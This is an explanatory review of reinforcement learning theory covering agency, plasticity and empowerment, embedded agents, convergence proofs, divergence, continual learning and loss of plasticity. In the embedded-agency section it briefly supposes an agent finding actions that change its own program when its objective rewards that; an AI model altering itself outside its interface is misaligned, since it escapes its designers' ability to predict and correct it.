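**Goal.** Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is always 0, and an observer can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs an extra principle to identify meaningful goals, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to attribute a goal when doing so helps explain or predict behaviour.

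Experiments reduce this freedom. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and a broken one doesn't, so only the working one behaves as if its goal were a room at 20°C. No experiment can rule out the reward of 0, but an observer can reasonably reject it because it predicts nothing. So the extra principle need not be arbitrary, even if the observer has to supply it.

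**Adaptation.** A program that looks up its action in a fixed table changes its actions in response to what it observes, but the table never changes. Whether to call it adaptive depends on whether changes in its actions are enough or the table must change too. A program that gives the same output whatever happens is not adaptive by any reasonable standard.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. In physics, speed is also relative to a reference frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. A theory of agency would need similar rules. In Jiang's work, the expected return of a given policy doesn't depend on the boundary, so it is one candidate for an invariant.

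### Being influenced and having influence

Once someone has fixed an interface, it is possible to measure how far the agent and environment influence each other. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the influence of an agent's observations on its actions its plasticity, and the influence of its actions on its observations its empowerment. Let Aᵢ and Oᵢ be the action and observation at step i, with the action coming first. Over n steps,

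- Plasticity = the sum, for i from 2 to n, of I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)
- Empowerment = the sum, for i from 1 to n, of I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X provides about Y to someone who already knows Z. Plasticity measures how much the agent's observations help to predict its next action once its earlier actions are known. The definitions are symmetrical, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence over Bob's bets is Bob's plasticity.

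Abel and colleagues prove that the two quantities add up to the total information the actions and observations share. This total can't exceed n times log₂ of the number of possible actions or possible observations, whichever number is smaller. An agent therefore can't reach the maximum of both over the same period.

They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. In the rightmost room, the mouse controls the light completely. At each of ten steps, the mouse either pulls the lever or doesn't, and sees the light either on or off, so the limit is 10 bits. In the leftmost room, a mouse that pulls whenever the light was last on has a plasticity of 9 bits and no empowerment. In the rightmost room, a mouse that pulls at random has an empowerment of 10 bits and no plasticity.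 The limit applies only within one period, so a mouse that alternates between the two rooms could have high plasticity in one period and high empowerment in the next.

The interface sets this limit before learning begins. OpenAI Five observed about 16,000 values and, on an average step, chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions. The number of actions limited the sum of its plasticity and empowerment to at most about 13 to 16 bits a step, so adding sensors would not have raised the limit. More sensors might still have improved its play, because the measure counts the bits that pass between agent and environment, regardless of how useful they are.

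As plasticity is defined, an agent can learn in a predictable environment and still have none. Suppose it learns chess against a program that always makes the same reply in the same position. The agent's own moves determine everything it observes, so its observations add no information beyond those moves, and its plasticity is zero even if it becomes a strong player. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this seems puzzling and suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or internal settings instead, which could give a better account of an agent that remembers only part of its past. The measurement would then depend on which internal parts someone chose to include, as well as on the interface.

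### Agents inside their environments

Every definition so far assumes that the agent and environment affect each other only through actions and observations. But a real agent is a physical part of its world, so heat can slow its processor, a fall can damage its memory, and its calculations use electricity that it might need for something else.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. They contrast a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can think about it as a whole, with an agent made of the same material as the world it acts on. The embedded agent can't hold a complete model of its world, as in the big world hypothesis, and it must also reason about itself as something that can break or change. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a formal model without a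 separate agent in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their model, the designer chooses only an initial program of limited length, which the environment then runs and may alter. The designer's problem is to find the initial program that leads to the best future.

Defenders of the usual model can reply that the boundary between agent and environment is a modelling choice. If a robot's memory might fail, the designer can count the memory as part of the environment, which may then return the wrong contents. Sutton and Barto recommend this treatment for anything the agent doesn't fully control. It works well for faults the designer can list.

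But the learning rule and the program that chooses actions also run on a physical chip. If the designer moves every part that could fail into the environment, no agent is left. So the designer has to assume that some part of the machine will work as specified, and engineer it to make that assumption nearly true.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how long the agent runs and what it can do. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something changes the agent without going through its interface. The chance of this happening within a month is about 0.3%, so the standard model is adequate for a month's work. Over ten years, the chance is about 31%. These figures assume that such events are accidents. If an agent can find actions that change its own program, and its objective gives it a reason to take them, the chance depends on what the agent has learned. A model with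 a fixed boundary can't predict that chance.

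## Whether learning comes to rest

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning consists of proofs that learning stops, though Sutton wants agents that keep learning indefinitely. An agent that has settled is easier to trust, because earlier tests of its behaviour still apply. Whether an agent settles, and on what, depends on its fixed parts as well as on its environment.

### A guarantee for tables

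The best-known proof is for Q-learning with a table of estimates. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that with probability 1 every estimate approaches the true value of its action, which is the expected return from taking the action once and behaving optimally from then on. Each assumption of the theorem depends on particular parts of the design.

| Assumption | Parts it depends on |
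|---|---|
| The world is a finite Markov decision process, and the agent can observe its state | Sensors, memory and time step |
| Each pair of state and action has its own entry | Agent basis |
| Rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1 | Reward function and discount factor |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Exploration |
| Step sizes shrink, but not too fast | Learning rule |

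To make the last assumption exact, let α₁, α₂ and so on be the step sizes the agent uses each time it tries one particular action in one particular state. Then

α₁ + α₂ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + … < ∞

Suppose the action ends the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. After n attempts, only 1/(n + 1) of the error in the starting estimate remains, and the estimate approaches 0.5. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, adding up to only about 0.64, and half of the starting error remains forever. A constant step size of 0.1 removes the starting error, but its squares add up to infinity, so the estimate never settles and typically lies about 0.11 above or below 0.5.

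The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and step size. To take an action in some state, a player searches the deck from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player searches further down. The bottom card contains the agent's starting estimates. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current estimates are exactly the values of playing this game optimally. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, so its values approach the true ones.

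In this theorem the estimates converge, but the agent has to keep trying inferior actions forever. Q-learning allows this because it estimates the value of optimal behaviour whatever the agent does. On-policy methods estimate the value of the behaviour the agent is following, including its exploration. Singh et al. point out that a convergence proof for an on-policy method must therefore specify more about how the agent explores.

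### How features determine the resting point

An agent that sees camera images cannot keep a separate entry for every image. It can describe each state by a few features and estimate the state's value as a weighted sum of them. In temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate for a state towards the sum of the reward it just received and γ times its estimate for the next state.

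Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the features and the policy are fixed and the agent updates states as it visits them, in one endless run. The estimates may still be wrong, because the features may be unable to express the true values. The bound on the final error is

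final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error the features allow

The error is a root mean square over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. The designer sets λ, which determines how much the method relies on later rewards instead of its own estimate of the next state's value. When γ is 0.9, the multiple is 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. The drawback of a high λ is that the sum of many later rewards varies more by chance.

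The multiple of 10 comes from two facts about the case λ = 0. Replacing every estimate by its target brings the estimates closer to the true values by a factor of at least γ. The features then force the result to the nearest values they can express. At the resting point these two effects balance, so

final error ≤ smallest error + γ × final error

which gives 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The nearest point lies at a right angle to the set of expressible values, so Pythagoras's theorem allows the errors to be squared before adding them. That reduces the multiple to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3.

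In a small example, an agent moves at random between states A and B, each equally likely at every step. It earns 1 whenever it leaves A and 0 whenever it leaves B. With γ at 0.9, the true values are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The table gives the resting points for λ = 0 and three choices of features.

| Features | Resting point (A, B) | Best the features allow (A, B) | Final error | Smallest error |
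|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, twice as large in B as in A | 1.05, 2.11 | 2.9, 5.8 | 3.57 | 2.06 |
| One, equal in both states | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One for each state | 5.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the first choice, the agent settles on estimates with 1.7 times the smallest possible error, and more experience won't improve them. It also ends up wrongly rating B above A. Both results follow from the designer's choice of feature.

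### When learning diverges

The guarantee for features fails if the agent updates states in proportions that don't match its visits. Suppose every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The agent estimates the value of state A as w and the value of the next state, B, as 2w, where w is a single learned weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, updating only A moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. If B leads back to A and the agent updates both in turn, the update at B multiplies w by 0.78. Each round then shrinks w by about 16%, and the estimates approach 0.

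In 1995 Leemon Baird showed that learning can diverge even if the agent updates every state equally often. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states and eight weights, and every reward is 0. The agent estimates the value of each of the first six states as 2wᵢ + w₈, and the value of the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. It is evaluating a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but it learns from the experience of a different policy, which visits all seven states equally often.

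The weights start at 1, except for w₇, which starts at 10, and γ is 0.99. The first six states therefore have an estimated value of 3 and the seventh 12. Each of the six estimates moves towards 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which raises w₈. But w₈ counts double in the seventh state, so the target rises too. The seventh state's update lowers its value, but its error is only −0.12, compared with 8.88 for each of the others. The weights grow without limit, even though setting them all to 0 would give exactly the right values.

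Sutton and Barto attribute such failures to combining three design choices, which they call the deadly triad: approximating values with features or a network, updating estimates from other estimates, and learning about one policy from experience generated by another. DQN combines all three, yet it learned to play Atari games. In 2018 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues tested many variants of DQN and found that its value estimates seldom grew without limit, though they often rose above any return the agent could have earned. Baird's example rules out a general guarantee of convergence, but it doesn't show that practical agents usually diverge.

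### Convergence for agents with finite memory

The classical theorems describe convergence in terms of the environment's states, which a real agent may be unable to observe. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it in terms of the agent's own states. An agent state covers everything inside the agent, including its weights, memory and step sizes. A bounded agent has finitely many such states. For example, an agent that stores only ten bits in total has 1,024.

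One definition of convergence in behaviour uses the agent's minimal size, the number of states in the smallest agent that could reproduce all its future behaviour. The agent's behaviour has converged once this number can no longer fall. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one of them forever. Its minimal size is 2 at first and 1 after the tenth step.

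The definition of convergence for performance uses distortion, the largest difference in expected performance between two moments at which the agent is in the same internal state. Suppose an agent with a single state always takes the same action, and the environment gives a reward of 0 for ten steps and 1 from then on. If performance means the next reward, the distortion is 1 until the reward changes and 0 afterwards. This agent's behaviour has converged from the start, but its performance does not converge until the reward changes. If the reward were always 0, the performance of the agent that alternated for ten steps would converge before its behaviour did.

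Distortion may also stop falling before it reaches 0. Abel and colleagues describe a Q-learning agent that keeps the same estimates for two states, one giving a reward of −1 and the other +1. The agent can be in the same internal state in either of them, so the distortion stays at 2. This shows that the agent's memory lacks information that affects its reward.

Under the definition for behaviour, every bounded agent's behaviour converges, even if the agent adjusts its weights forever. This is because minimal size is a whole number that never rises and cannot fall below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. The final size is more informative. An agent with a ten-bit weight that settles on one action ends with a size of 1, while one that keeps adjusting the weight may need all 1,024 states.

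Finite memory also conflicts with the assumptions of the Q-learning theorem. If an agent can store only finitely many different step sizes, one of them is the smallest above 0. If the agent keeps taking nonzero steps forever, the squares of its step sizes add up to infinity. If it eventually takes only steps of 0, the sum of its step sizes is finite. Both cases violate the theorem's conditions. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can converge in the classical sense. For an agent that runs for a few years, this limit hardly matters, because its step sizes can become very small before they reach the smallest it can store.

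### Learning relative to a basis

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, describes learning as a search through an agent basis by a learning rule σ. It makes this description precise by defining two relations between an agent and a basis.

- A basis generates an agent λ if some learning rule over it reproduces the agent's behaviour, so that λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur.
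- An agent reaches a basis if, after at least one history that can occur, it behaves like a single member of the basis in every possible continuation.

An agent is a continual learner relative to a basis if the basis generates the agent and the agent never reaches the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learners relative to the chosen basis. The definition of a continual learner is strict, since even a one-in-a-million chance of settling disqualifies an agent. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions, which would require settling only with high probability or only approximately.

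Abel and colleagues' main example is a set of ten grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step the agent has a 0.1% chance of being moved to another world, and it cannot see which world it is in. The basis is the set of policies that take a random action 15% of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. No single policy in the basis is best in every world, so the best agents must keep switching policies. In 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more on average than Q-learning whose step size shrank to 0. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising. The shrinking step sizes that produce convergence in a fixed world are harmful here.

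Whether an agent counts as still learning depends on the basis. In the earlier example with two doors, a light comes on above the rewarding door. If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", an agent that always opens the door under the light keeps switching between them forever, so it counts as a continual learner. The same agent has been settled from the first step if the basis contains "follow the light". Most people would say that this agent is reacting to a light and not learning.

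The same ambiguity affects more capable agents. AdA adapted to unfamiliar games without changing its weights, so it has settled relative to the set of all weight settings. But relative to a set of behaviours that each ignore earlier attempts, it keeps learning for as long as new games arrive. Abel and colleagues prove that adding the best agents to the basis turns a continual problem into an ordinary one, unless the only available agents are the members of the basis and the best agents.

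Their first defence is a conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence needs some reference object, whose choice will be arbitrary. Their second is that in practice the choice isn't arbitrary, because designers pick a network they have the resources to run and a learning rule that works on it. The second defence is persuasive for engineering. If a company wants to know whether its product will change after release, the relevant basis is the set of weight settings, or weight settings and stored memories if the product has both. But the definition doesn't establish which agents are really learning. The claim that an agent never stops learning is incomplete without a basis, just as the claim that a car is moving is incomplete without something it is moving relative to.

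Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, basis and environment, whether the agent reaches the basis. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

### When it pays to keep learning

In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued that an agent can benefit from continuing to learn even in a world that never changes. They distinguish converging to one solution from tracking, which means following whichever solution is best at the moment. In their simplest example, an agent wanders between the black and white parts of its world and predicts the colour it will see, using a single adjustable number. The rules of this world never change, but the best number depends on where the agent is, so an agent that tracks predicts better than any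 agent that converges.

The same result held in computer Go on a small board, where a program that kept adjusting its evaluation to the current position beat one that had converged on a single evaluation for all positions. An evaluation with few features cannot be accurate for every position, but adjusting it can make it more accurate for the positions likely to come up next.

Tracking helps only if the agent's surroundings stay similar for long enough. The agent whose best number alternated between +1 and −1 gained a lot from tracking because it spent 1,000 steps in each region. If it spent only ten steps in each, correcting a tenth of its error per step would give an average squared error of about 1.02, slightly worse than the 1 it would get by never learning. Correcting half the error per step would reduce the average to about 0.53. Whether continued learning helps therefore depends on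 the step size as well as the world, which is one reason Sutton wants agents to learn their own step sizes.

Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues developed the connection between continual learning and limited resources in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They define the agent's objective as maximizing its long-run average reward with limited computation per step. Some of the agent's error comes from forgetting, when it loses useful information it once had, and some from implasticity, when it fails to take in new information. An agent with limited capacity often has to accept more of one to reduce the other. On this account, an agent may be right to forget what it knows about a place to which it will never return.

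These arguments are stronger than the evidence from large experiments, partly because researchers have few suitable environments. Most benchmarks divide experience into episodes with a reset after each, or create change artificially by switching tasks. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) introduced AgarCL, an environment without episodes based on the online game Agar.io. A cell grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and its situation changes as it grows. The full game was difficult for standard algorithms, including DQN and PPO (the learning rule of OpenAI Five). This makes it a useful test, but a low score doesn't show that an agent needed to keep learning. To show that, researchers have to compare an agent that keeps learning with a copy whose weights are frozen.

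### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network may also stop learning when there is still something to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, studied this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Plasticity here means the ability to learn new things, not the measure of information flowing from observations to actions.

In one experiment, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones. In a 2023 preprint, Dohare and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a purely linear network. These scores measured how well the network learned the current task, so the decline wasn't due to forgetting old ones. The same problem occurred in reinforcement learning, where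 a standard PPO agent became worse at adapting when the friction under a simulated four-legged robot changed every two million steps.

Many of the networks' units had become dead, giving the same output whatever the input. The remaining units had become more alike, so they provided fewer distinct features to combine. The weights had grown large, so an ordinary update made relatively little difference. The basis still contained every setting of the weights, but gradient descent could no longer reach good ones from the weights it had arrived at.

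Dohare and colleagues suggest that a network learns well at first because its weights start out small and random, which gives it a variety of features. Ordinary training provides this randomness only once. Their algorithm, continual backprop, keeps providing it:

1. It trains the network by ordinary gradient descent.
2. It keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
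3. It occasionally replaces the least useful units among those old enough to judge. A new unit gets small random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at 0, so adding it does not change what the network already does, as in the surgery on OpenAI Five. The algorithm replaces units slowly, at one every 100 updates when 1,000 units are eligible and the replacement rate is 1 in 100,000 per update. The designer fixes the replacement rate, the age at which a unit becomes eligible and the distribution from which new weights are drawn.

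Continual backprop kept its accuracy over thousands of image tasks. Penalising large weights also helped, and Dohare and colleagues got their best results on the simulated robot by combining the two methods. In 2023, Dohare, Qingfeng Lan and Rupam Mahmood found that a PPO agent's performance can collapse after long training even if the task never changes. As the agent improves, its experiences change, so its network still has to learn from changing data.

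Clare Lyle and colleagues concluded in 2024 that dead units are only one of several independent causes of plasticity loss, and that dealing with one cause is not always enough. They combined a penalty on large weights with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer. This maintained plasticity in artificial tasks and helped in Atari games, without replacing any units. In 2025 Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that replacing individual weights worked better than replacing whole units in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation. In larger networks without it, the two methods did equally well.

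Loss of plasticity therefore seems to result from particular architectures and learning rules, not from neural networks in general. The remedies are less well tested in very large models, and they don't prevent forgetting, so a network may learn its 2,000th task as easily as its first but have forgotten the tasks in between.

### Foundations for learning without end

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that researchers who want agents to learn forever still rely on assumptions from the theory of agents that stop learning. The paper lists four of these assumptions and proposes a replacement for each.

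| Usual assumption | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| The environment is a Markov decision process, usually one in which the agent can return to earlier states | Any process that produces observations from the history so far |
| Learning should produce a lasting result, such as an optimal policy | Learning should produce good behaviour in response to experience |
| The expected sum of rewards measures success | Hindsight rationality measures success |
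| Benchmarks consist of repeated episodes | Benchmarks have no resets and no obvious Markov state |

Bowling and Elelimy say the old assumptions are hard to replace separately because they support one another. For example, searching for an optimal policy makes sense only if a fixed best policy exists, which researchers ensure by assuming a Markov decision process. Bowling and Elelimy still keep the reward, and assume that the goal satisfies the axioms of the reward hypothesis, including the one about delay.

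Hindsight rationality compares an agent with altered versions of itself. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing each of them with "always go left". The agent's regret for not making this change is

the average over all steps t of (return over the next H steps with φ − return over the next H steps without it)

Both returns start from the history the agent actually had at step t. The agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches 0 or less over time. Bowling and Elelimy want this to hold in every environment.

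That last requirement is essential. Suppose only the left door gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 rounds, then only the right door does for the next 1,000, and so on. An agent that always goes left averages 0.5 per round, and so does one that always goes right. The first agent therefore has no long-run regret relative to either fixed policy, even though it never learns. But if only the right door ever gives the reward, that agent has a regret of 1 per round. To avoid regret in both environments, an agent has to respond to its experience.

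Bowling and Elelimy argue that an agent can estimate what it would have earned with a different policy if it acts randomly enough to sometimes take the actions that policy would have chosen. The agent gives those occasions more weight in the estimate. This is a standard method, but the estimates become very noisy when the two policies differ over many steps.

A harder problem is that the measure covers only situations the agent has reached. Suppose an agent walks into a pit on its first day and can never get out or earn anything again. From then on, every policy earns 0, so the agent's average regret approaches 0. By this measure, the agent would be adapting well. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that their measure cannot be used to rank agents, because different agents encounter different situations. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well, and accept that comparing agents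 may still require the expected return. A designer who cares about irreversible mistakes would still need another measure.

Part of Bowling and Elelimy's case against Markov decision processes concerns ergodicity. Roughly, an environment is ergodic if the past eventually stops mattering, so long-run averages don't depend on where the agent began. A common version of the assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Bowling and Elelimy object that in the real world nobody returns to exactly the same state. For example, a reader cannot go back to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

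Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, reply that ergodicity and continual learning are compatible. They prove that a continual problem, as Abel and colleagues define it, can have either an ergodic or a non-ergodic environment. Their ergodic example has one state and two actions. The first action is better for n steps, the second for the next m steps, and the pattern repeats forever, so the best agent never settles on either. In their non-ergodic example, the agent starts at random in one of two sealed rooms, and the best action in each room keeps changing.

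The ergodic example also depends on the basis. An agent that knew n and m and could count steps could follow one rule forever. The agent in the example has to keep adapting only because its basis leaves out this rule. Rojas and Lee suggest an example that fits the big world hypothesis better, in which the world never changes but is too large for the agent's few features, so the agent must keep refitting them as it moves around.

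Rojas and Lee need the assumption for agents that care about risk as well as average reward. They argue that an agent that learns forever must be able to assess risk from a finite stretch of recent experience and to keep revising that assessment. Measuring the risk of the total reward at a fixed final date fails one of these requirements. If the date is infinitely far off, the agent would need infinite memory, and if it isn't, nothing that happens afterwards can affect the assessment. Rojas and Lee instead average the risk of each step's reward over time. In a small test with two worlds, their agent learned to stay in one world when it was indifferent to risk, and moved to the other as they made it more cautious. In another test, it moved to whichever world was less risky as the rewards changed.

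Their proof shows that ergodicity and continual learning are compatible, but it doesn't address the objection that the real world is not ergodic. Rojas and Lee assume ergodicity within each phase of a changing environment, so that the agent can measure long-run averages before the next change. The assumption no longer helps if the phases are too short for that, or if one of them contains a pit the agent can't escape.
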